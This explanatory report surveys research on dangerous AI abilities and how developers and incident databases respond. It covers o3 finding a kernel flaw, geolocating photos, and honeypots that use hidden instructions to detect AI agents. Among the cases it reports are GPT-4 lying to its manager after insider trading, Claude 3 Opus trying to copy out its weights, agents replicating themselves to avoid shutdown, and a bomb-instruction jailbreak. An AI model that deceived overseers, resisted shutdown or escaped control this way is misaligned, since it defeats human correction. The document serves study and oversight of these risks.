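Heelan then gave o3 much more of the code, roughly 12,000 lines according to Upwind's *Linux kernel SMB 0-day vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 uncovered using ChatGPT o3*. This time o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but Heelan noticed that another report described a flaw he had not known about. When one connection logs off, the kernel can free memory that another connection is still using. To spot this, o3 had to reason about how simultaneous connections share data. Willison's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* quotes Heelan as saying that, as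 far as he knew, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of that nature.

Heelan still did much of the work. He chose the software and the code, read the reports and recognised the one that mattered. Someone unfamiliar with ksmbd would have had trouble telling that report from the false alarms. o3 did not turn the flaw into a working attack. The finding helped defenders, and the official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, links to changes in the kernel's code.

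### Working out where a photograph was taken

Within days of o3's release in April 2025, ordinary users found that it could also work out where photographs had been taken. They uploaded pictures to ChatGPT and shared its answers on social media. The model could zoom in on parts of an image and reason about details such as street layouts, buildings and plants. A stalker could use this ability to find someone who had posted a picture without naming the place.

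People are more likely to share a striking success than a wrong guess, so these posts cannot show how often o3 was right. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo et al., 2025) measured o3's accuracy on 50 photographs of people in real surroundings. o3 placed 60% of them within a mile of the true location, though with so few photographs the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. A mile is usually too far to identify a house, but it may be enough for someone who already knows the person. The test did not measure uplift over a search engine, since no group of people tried to locate the same photographs with one.

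### Decoy servers for AI attackers

Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, looked for people already using AI agents to attack computers. In autumn 2024 it put honeypots on the internet, which are decoy servers that look easy to break into and that security researchers have long used to study attackers. Palisade had to distinguish AI agents from the simple programs that constantly try to log in to any server they can reach.

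Palisade used two tests to identify AI agents among the attackers targeting its decoys. The decoys' replies contained hidden instructions that a language model would tend to follow but an ordinary program would ignore. Palisade then measured how quickly the attacker responded, because a person who understood the instructions would take longer than a model to act on them. In roughly three months, the decoys recorded about 8.1 million attempts and eight possible AI agents. By April 2025, the count had reached more than 11 million attempts but still eight possible agents, two of which Palisade had confirmed.

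Finding two AI agents in 11 million attempts suggests that AI attacks of this kind were very rare at the time. It does not establish how rare they were across the internet, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would go undetected and a careful attacker might avoid such an easy target. Confirming that an attacker was an AI agent also does not show who ran it or why, and it could have been another researcher's test.

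### From a tested ability to its use

Fang and colleagues showed in February 2024 that a GPT-4 agent could break into mock websites, yet more than a year later Palisade had confirmed only two agents attacking its decoys. One explanation, following Rohlf's point about existing tools, is that criminals already had cheap programs for breaking into weak servers and little reason to pay for a language model to do it.

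Using models to locate photos spread much faster because it took only a picture and a question. Heelan needed expertise to get something useful from o3, and the Zurich team needed a chain of models, a reviewer and accounts that Reddit would not remove. In these cases, how soon people used an ability seems to have depended more on how much work they still had to do than on how well the model performed. A product that automates that work can quickly reduce it, so the low count from Palisade's decoys in 2025 is a poor guide to counts in later years.

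## Staged scenarios of deception and self-copying

Palisade's decoy servers could only record attacks that somebody chose to launch. Researchers might wait a long time for a clear case of a model lying to its employer or copying itself to another machine, so they invent a situation, give the model a role and some tools, and watch what it does. The test harms nobody, and the researchers can rerun it with one detail changed to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

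A staged scenario can show that a behaviour is possible. How often it happens in ordinary use also depends on how often the model meets a situation like the staged one. If $P(s)$ is the share of conversations that involve situation $s$, the overall rate is

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{behaviour} \mid s)$$

The experiment estimates the last term for one situation and leaves $P(s)$ unknown. Suppose one conversation in a million resembles a certain scenario, and a model lies in half of those. That situation would then add one lie per two million conversations, or 500 lies for a service that handles a billion conversations.

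### A simulated trading firm

In November 2023, at the UK government's AI summit, Apollo Research showed a video of GPT-4 working for an invented investment firm called WhiteStone. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) reports that a user told the model the firm had been struggling for several quarters. The user then passed on a tip about a surprise merger that would raise a company's share price, and warned that WhiteStone's management would be unhappy to learn that the model had traded on it.

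GPT-4 at first decided the trade was too risky. The user reminded it that the merger announcement was only hours away, said the firm might not survive a downturn in the industry, and added, "We're all counting on you." GPT-4 wrote that the risk of not acting seemed to outweigh the risk of insider trading, and made the trade. In a separate chat with its manager, it attributed the trade to market information and internal discussion, and it lied when she questioned it directly.

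According to Hogg, nobody told GPT-4 to break the law or hide anything. Before trading, it wrote that it needed plausible deniability, so its false report was probably not the kind of factual error chatbots often make.

But the script set up almost all the conditions for the lie, including an illegal tip, a desperate firm and managers who would disapprove. GPT-4 may just have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a trader under pressure. An agent that places real orders would do the same damage either way, so this explanation matters mainly for predicting when the behaviour will occur.

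GPT-4 changed course after the user applied pressure, which suggests that the pressure mattered. However, the user added a deadline, a threat to the firm and a personal appeal, and repeated the tip, so any of these could have caused the change. Separating their effects would take many runs with each one removed in turn. Hogg describes a single conversation, which isn't enough to estimate how often GPT-4 changes course under such pressure.

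In a later experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. This difference is strong evidence that the staged threat triggered the behaviour. The wide range suggests that the rate also depended heavily on the details of the test.

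### Fudan University's copying experiment

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested whether AI models can copy themselves rather than whether they tend to. The four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai told two agents to replicate themselves, one running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both models have open weights, which the test required because an agent built on a model like GPT-4 can't access the weights it would need to copy.

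A trial succeeded if it ended with a second agent that was running, worked like the first and did not depend on it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 98% and 24% to 76%, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. Neither model refused in any trial.

The set-up gave the agents a lot of help. Each agent started in a folder containing its own weights and code, including scripts for starting the model. It had a command line and a machine powerful enough to run two copies. The agent software prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and list what it did not yet know. The published log also contains a reminder never to give up. In the ten counted trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original. Pan and colleagues had earlier got an agent to copy itself to a second computer on a local network,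 but moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

Some failures were basic. In three trials, Llama did not find a way to make a working copy, and in some cases it started a dummy program instead of the model. In another trial, an agent ended the run by shutting down its own model over a suspected conflict between programs, which is hard to reconcile with any drive to survive.

Pan and colleagues also reported that an agent could copy itself to avoid shutdown. They added code that detected an attempt to stop the agent and sent it a command to replicate first, which it did. This shows that a person could build an agent that is hard to switch off, but the researchers did not test whether the model would resist shutdown without such a command.

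*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models. This time the agents had to log in to a separate environment, using credentials the researchers supplied, and install missing software. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as nine. One had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Models with higher general ability tended to succeed more often (correlation of 0.69).

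### Was it more than copying files?

System administrators routinely copy files and start programs, and might automate both with a short script. Pan and colleagues replied that their task was "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the copy had to run independently and be able to copy itself, and nobody gave the agent a list of steps. Some runs in the first study took more than 30 steps. In one run, the usual tools for checking a network connection were missing, so the agent wrote its own and corrected it over about seven rounds.

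This is a good answer to the objection that the task was trivial. But the same skills make an agent useful for maintaining servers, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that removing AI-related material from a model's training would also weaken its coding.

The permissions are a more serious limitation. The agents did not have to earn money, rent a server or get past any real security. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes making money and acquiring computing power in its account of autonomous replication, but Pan and colleagues treat acquiring resources as a separate ability. They add that people increasingly give agents access to other devices, and that an agent might come across login details while doing something else. Both are plausible, but the finding is still about agents that already have access to a suitable machine.

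Pan and colleagues also argued that OpenAI and Google had underestimated the risk from their own models, since weaker models had passed the Fudan test. But the companies had set different tasks. One of OpenAI's required the model to build a service that authenticated its users through the Bitcoin network. The Fudan group did not test OpenAI's o1 on the Fudan task, so the comparison can't show that OpenAI missed anything. The group's complaint that companies publish too little about their agent software is fairer, because outsiders need those details to find out why the results differ.

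In response to the objection that they had told the agents to replicate, the researchers said a criminal could do the same. That is enough to defend the claim that the agents are able to replicate. To find out whether an agent would copy itself without being told, the researchers staged a software upgrade. They asked the agent to analyse a file and try to keep the system running through the upgrade. According to the file, the old version would shut down permanently because it might replicate. The agent copied itself to another machine.

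Pan and colleagues describe this as copying "without explicit instructions". They had not explicitly told the model to copy itself, but they had asked it to keep operating, and the file had mentioned replication, so the scenario came close to requesting the behaviour it was meant to detect. They describe a successful run but do not report a success rate.

### Testing the steps separately

*RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into its parts: obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. The tests run in closed environments with simulated banks and cloud providers.

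In the first results, the best model succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions, it did so in nine. Models could rent servers and handle cryptocurrency, but all failed a test that required fooling an identity check.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access. The Fudan agents had done well at installation, but they had access to their own start-up scripts, whereas the institute's tasks include setting up a lasting deployment from scratch.

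A 60% score on separate steps does not mean a 60% chance of completing the whole process. If an agent had to pass four stages, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would get through all four only

$$0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

of the time, and a real attempt would also have to stay undetected. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. As with the biology question sets, a low score on these tests is more informative than a high one.

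The scores could also understate ability. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no model writing that it intended to underperform, although a few noticed the evaluation and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning. The institute had also not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

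### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an experiment that combined more of the steps in self-copying than earlier work had. They told agents to break into another machine and install a working model there. Open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because they had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

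| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The last column is a better measure of ability because refusals can hide what a model can do. GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15% when all runs are counted. The open and closed models used different agent software, so comparisons between them are less reliable than the increase measured from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

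Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. This result supports the Fudan group's reply that replication takes more than copying files. Air and colleagues had built the targets with a single simple flaw and no defensive software, so the result does not show that breaking in is generally easier than replicating.

In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. They had placed each copy's next target at a known address.

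Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the research, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening, because sending about 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every step would be conspicuous. Air and colleagues argue that such transfers are routine where people run AI models, and they are probably right. Those are also the places with hardware that can run a copy. But few servers on the internet have that hardware, and the researchers expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding ones that an agent can reach and break into.

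Anthropic has since run its own simplified tests, with some security steps removed. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. In Palisade's chain, a 27-billion-parameter model sometimes managed it against easy targets but failed in two-thirds of the runs in which it tried.

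## How the developers responded

Outside researchers who find a dangerous ability in a commercial model can publish their findings, but only the developer can retrain the model, change its filters or withdraw it.

If a company tightens its safeguards a month after an outside study, the timing alone is weak evidence that the study prompted the change, because developers run their own tests and often plan safeguards months before a release. A finding clearly prompted a response when the response would make no sense without it, or when someone involved has explained the connection.

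| What the developer did | Documented case | Did an outside finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no public reply | DeepSeek on biological risk, February to June 2025 | Not applicable |
| Issued a statement | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on advice their chatbots gave scientists, April 2026 | Yes |
| Asked researchers to withhold details | OpenAI on the prompts from the one-day study, 2024 | Yes |
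| Patched a weakness | Anthropic on a jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | A government restriction was the immediate cause |
| Adopted the outsiders' test | Anthropic and others, with the Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Yes |
| Tightened safeguards | Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 | At most in part |

### Responses that left the model unchanged

In February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic claimed that a DeepSeek model had no safeguards against giving out hard-to-find information on biological weapons. DeepSeek appears not to have answered with any test results. Four months later, Ho and Berg knew of no information from the company about whether it had tested for biological risk. They found none from xAI, Mistral or Alibaba either, so DeepSeek's silence was not unusual and may have been unrelated to Amodei's claim.

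DeepSeek published a general safety evaluation of R1 with its Nature paper that September, and the results broadly agreed with what outside testers had reported in January. Journal reviewers can ask for such information, so peer review may have prompted the evaluation more than Cisco's or Enkrypt AI's findings did. DeepSeek still had not blocked every known attack by 2026, when FAR.AI was able to use an old public jailbreak on V4-Pro.

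In April 2026, the New York Times published transcripts in which chatbots gave scientists advice on biological weapons. According to SFist (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They also acknowledged continuing risks and promised stronger safeguards.

A chatbot can help even when it reveals nothing secret, which weakens the companies' point about public information. GPT-4, for example, had sometimes saved OpenAI's testers hours of searching. The companies had better reason to doubt real-world harm, since experts still thought that an attack would take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

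The clearest case of a developer asking researchers to withhold details involved Fang and colleagues' study of one-day vulnerabilities. They told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts to the public. The request limited what other people could read but did not change GPT-4.

It is hard to say how much protection this gave. The prompt was only 1,056 tokens (roughly 800 words), and a competent attacker could write another. But GPT-4 had done far worse on the group's mock websites without detailed instructions and documents, so the prompt's wording may matter.

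### A patch under government pressure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it soon afterwards because of a jailbreak that affected its cybersecurity safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, and made the model available worldwide again the next day. Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* describes the same policy as covering two Anthropic models, which the Commerce Department restricted until the company fixed ways around their safeguards.

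No matter who found the jailbreak, the restriction gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to fix it quickly than a research paper could have. The case therefore doesn't show that developers patch weaknesses whenever outsiders report them.

Fixing one jailbreak is also weak evidence that a model will resist the next one, as CAISI's hijacking tests of an upgraded Claude model had shown. Testers can check a patch better by trying new attacks as well as the one the company fixed.

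### The Virology Capabilities Test in company reports

Outside researchers clearly influence a developer when it adopts a test they built. By June 2025, two months after the Virology Capabilities Test came out, Ho and Berg counted it among the three public tests that appeared most often in developers' latest accounts of biological risk. Developers including Anthropic used it in their system cards.

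Question sets like this one made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Unlike most of the companies' other evaluations, they let outsiders look at sample questions and compare models from different developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI each run a private trial, readers cannot tell how one company's model would have done in the other's trial.

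Adopting a test doesn't commit the company to acting on the score. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, more than any other developer Ho and Berg examined, and gave more detail on each. Even so, readers could not work out what some of the results meant. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Ho and Berg asked what a threshold of five times that score would mean, since

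$$5 \times 25\% = 125\%$$

is impossible if the maximum is 100%. The scoring may have allowed for higher totals, but Anthropic had not published it. A public question set therefore made one part of the company's assessment easier to check, while the reasoning that combined all ten results stayed largely out of view.

### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections are meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

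Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as writing that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, because the model's relevant knowledge and abilities had kept improving. The company did not claim that the model had reached that level of danger. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk.

The virology test had come out only a month before the decision, but it was one of ten evaluations, and Anthropic had created the safety level in advance. Outside researchers probably contributed to the decision by supplying a good test, though the available evidence doesn't show that their published results caused it.

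OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level for several kinds of ability. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing a model at this level, and strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

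In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious.

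On one difficult biology test, the agent answered four of ten questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for o3. The Wilson interval for the agent's 40% score runs from 17% to 69%, so the result could be a reason for concern but is not a precise estimate. The larger problem is that OpenAI defined the level by uplift, which no question set can measure directly.

A month before the agent's launch, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some successors of o3 to be High (Fortune, 2025). An outside finding in July is therefore unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High. The virology score o3 received in April was not enough on its own either, since OpenAI did not treat any model as High before the agent.

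### GPT-5's rating and what users asked it

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration, doing homework or building an explosive. OpenAI trained the model to give as much help as it could within safety limits, rather than mainly to accept or refuse such requests. OpenAI reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

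A Wall Street Journal report in July 2026 gave a less favourable account of GPT-5, drawing on current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

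The Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) relays the claim that biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Some answers were clear enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, which US law did not require.

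OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It also said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It contacts the police when it judges that a request poses a credible real-world danger. Newsit describes a slightly narrower rule, under which the risk to other people must also be immediate.

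Experts reviewed these answers, which makes them better evidence of danger than the raw compliance rates in most refusal tests. But "some" could mean only a few, and the published summaries do not separate answers about biological weapons from answers about poisons, which are often much easier to make. The experts also judged what the model wrote but did not test whether a reader could carry it out. Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

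The bans are consistent with part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI lists monitoring among its possible safeguards, meaning that people and software catch users who get harmful help from a model before the harm becomes unacceptable. These users were caught, but only after they had the answers, and losing a ChatGPT account doesn't stop anyone from using what they have read. This makes the decision not to contact the authorities especially important. It is defensible if the users were curious students, but much less so if any of them planned to cause harm. OpenAI was in a better position to judge that than anyone outside.

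In the reply relayed by Pearl and The Decoder, OpenAI does not explain why it lowered GPT-5's rating. In July 2026, the page for GPT-5's system card still included OpenAI's wording about a precautionary approach, according to ConductAtlas, which logs changes to company documents. A system card describes the decision at launch, so the old wording does not contradict the Journal, but readers would not have learned from it that the rating had changed.

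*OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that NBC News got several OpenAI models to give weapons instructions in October 2025. This result is compatible with GPT-5 being rated below High, because the rating covers what a model can do, while NBC tested whether models would refuse. But the rating also affects safeguards, because OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards only once a model is rated High.

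In August 2026, a month after the Journal's report, OpenAI treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, including the default model for free ChatGPT users, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The report probably did not prompt this decision, because OpenAI had been treating some products as High for more than a year.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked most closely under its Preparedness Framework. An earlier beta version of the framework had listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy.

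Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

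OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, citing in particular its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws requiring labels showing where digital content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

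Persuasion experiments partly support OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion, most of which fades within months, but nobody has shown how to convert that shift into an estimate of deaths or economic damage. A manipulated election could still do severe damage and might be hard to reverse, so the case for the decision depends on how unlikely OpenAI thinks that outcome is.

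OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "Research Categories", a group for abilities that fail the five criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, such as autonomous replication and nuclear risks. The blogger thezvi objected to this omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Persuasion fails the criteria, which explains why OpenAI stopped tracking it but not why OpenAI left it out of this group, because every ability in the group fails them too. OpenAI did promise to keep studying its models' persuasive abilities outside the framework.

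Other experts were divided over the change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of Brookings argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle the risk, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

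Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. This leaves more of the testing to outside researchers, who can run experiments on a released model but cannot delay its launch. Nothing suggests that an outside finding led OpenAI to drop the assessments. Eleven days later, the moderators of r/changemyview revealed the Zurich experiment. The largest laboratory study of AI persuasion was still collecting data at the time.

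Under the same update, outside findings could weaken safeguards. If another developer releases a High model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other company. OpenAI also considers public evidence about rivals' safeguards when deciding what protections a model needs, so a finding that a competitor's model is easy to jailbreak could become an argument for relaxing OpenAI's rules.

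### Bug bounties that excluded model safety

OpenAI promises to check any reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing and then to review those safeguards. In practice, outside researchers have had trouble getting such evidence to the company.

In September 2024, a hacker known as Amadon tried to report a problem with ChatGPT through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. The chatbot had refused a direct request for bomb-making instructions, but gave increasingly specific ones once Amadon disguised the request (Paganini, 2024, *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb*). An explosives expert consulted by TechCrunch confirmed that someone could use the instructions to make a bomb.

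Bugcrowd, the company that ran the programme, replied that the problem concerned model safety and did not meet the programme's criteria. It invited Amadon to report the problem through another channel. The rule makes some sense. A programmer can often fix an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas a jailbreak may be one of countless wordings that work, and a company that paid for each might spend a lot without making the model much safer. But the rule also excluded a flaw with obvious physical dangers from the scheme that hackers already knew how to use.

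### Terms of use and the case for a safe harbour

Researchers who test safeguards have also had to worry about losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), 23 researchers examined the rules of seven AI companies. The rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work needed to find weaknesses, including jailbreaks. The companies could close the accounts of researchers who broke the rules, or sue them.

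The 23 researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. In the case they describe most fully, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Daniel Kang, one of the 23 researchers, had a group that broke those rules in its hacking experiments.

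Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented. They did notice that the rules affected which models people tested. Most of the work was on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to access. If other companies' models had fewer published problems, that may partly be because fewer people had tested them.

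Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US laws on computer access and copyright protection. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at their private data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic had kept in their existing policies for security research.

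The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve projects in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or a company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what people had done, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for accounts, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, while a company has to decide within minutes or days whether an account asking about weapons belongs to a researcher. Approving researchers in advance would address that problem but exclude people without an institution behind them, such as Amadon. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal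 prosecution.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is one of the few policy changes that outsiders can show they caused. Longpre and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, reported the change and said it was still unclear exactly which activities the new wording protected.

A safe harbour at one company does not alert other developers to the flaws found there. In 2025, Longpre and an overlapping group of researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security, and a shared system for passing each report to every developer it might affect. They borrowed the idea from the CVE catalogue in computer security. Sharing reports makes sense for jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on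 another's, as some written by R1 did. But sharing jailbreaks widely is also risky, because one that works on an open-weight model stays useful to attackers after it has been disclosed.

### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI has since opened a channel for at least some of the problems that its bounty programme once turned away. A page archived by ConductAtlas lists an "OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty" post from 9 July 2026. The new programme covers only one kind of risk, which is narrower than the protection Longpre and colleagues wanted, and it might not have covered Amadon's report about explosives.

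Developers have also given outside testers more access to models before release, as OpenAI did when it let SecureBio test GPT-5.5. This gives a company time to act on what the testers find before customers get the model, although the company still decides who can test it and for how long.

According to Newsit, members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills that would require AI companies to tell the authorities about signs that users are seeking information on weapons of mass destruction or other serious threats. Such a law would have applied to at least some of the conversations that OpenAI responded to by closing accounts.

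## How incident trackers decide what to record

A finding may enter one of the public databases that track AI failures, whether or not the developer responds to it. Journalists and policymakers use these databases to describe how AI is going wrong. For example, the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine both used data from MIT's tracker to report trends, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). These trends leave out any finding that is not in the tracker.

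Two of the best-known trackers, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor, collect events. Laboratory tests usually harm nobody, so they don't fit well in these trackers. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems, so a test result can be an entry by itself.

### The AI Incident Database

Human editors decide what the AI Incident Database (AIID) records. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The events are "alleged" because AIID records what public sources claim and does not rule on whether they are right.

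An event counts as near harm only if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system prevented that harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses to help a would-be attacker has not caused a near-harm event.

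The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses the category "issue" for an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". AIID did not have this category for its first two years. According to the database's history, the people who gathered its earliest entries left out results that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. By late 2022, a backlog of reports about risks had built up in the review queue.

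In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave the example of an article about how slight changes to a street sign could completely fool a machine-learning system. They labelled it "Not an incident" because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It would be an incident if someone altered a real stop sign and a self-driving car drove past it into another vehicle.

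The distinction between a flaw and the harm it causes is borrowed from computer security, which treats a known flaw in web server software as different from a server that has exposed private data. McGregor and colleagues argued that people should not need to see an exposure before they fix the flaw.

### From a submission to a numbered incident

Anyone can submit a report to AIID. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. The submission form has fields for its title, author, dates, web address and full text. The submitter marks it as an incident or an issue, and adds an incident number if AIID already has a record of the same event.

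An editor checks the source of each report and searches for existing records of the event. If the event is already recorded, the editor attaches the report to that incident. If the event is new and qualifies, the editor creates a numbered incident with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The record also lists the alleged developer, the deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. If the report doesn't describe a qualifying event, the editor keeps it as an issue, without an incident number, or leaves it out.

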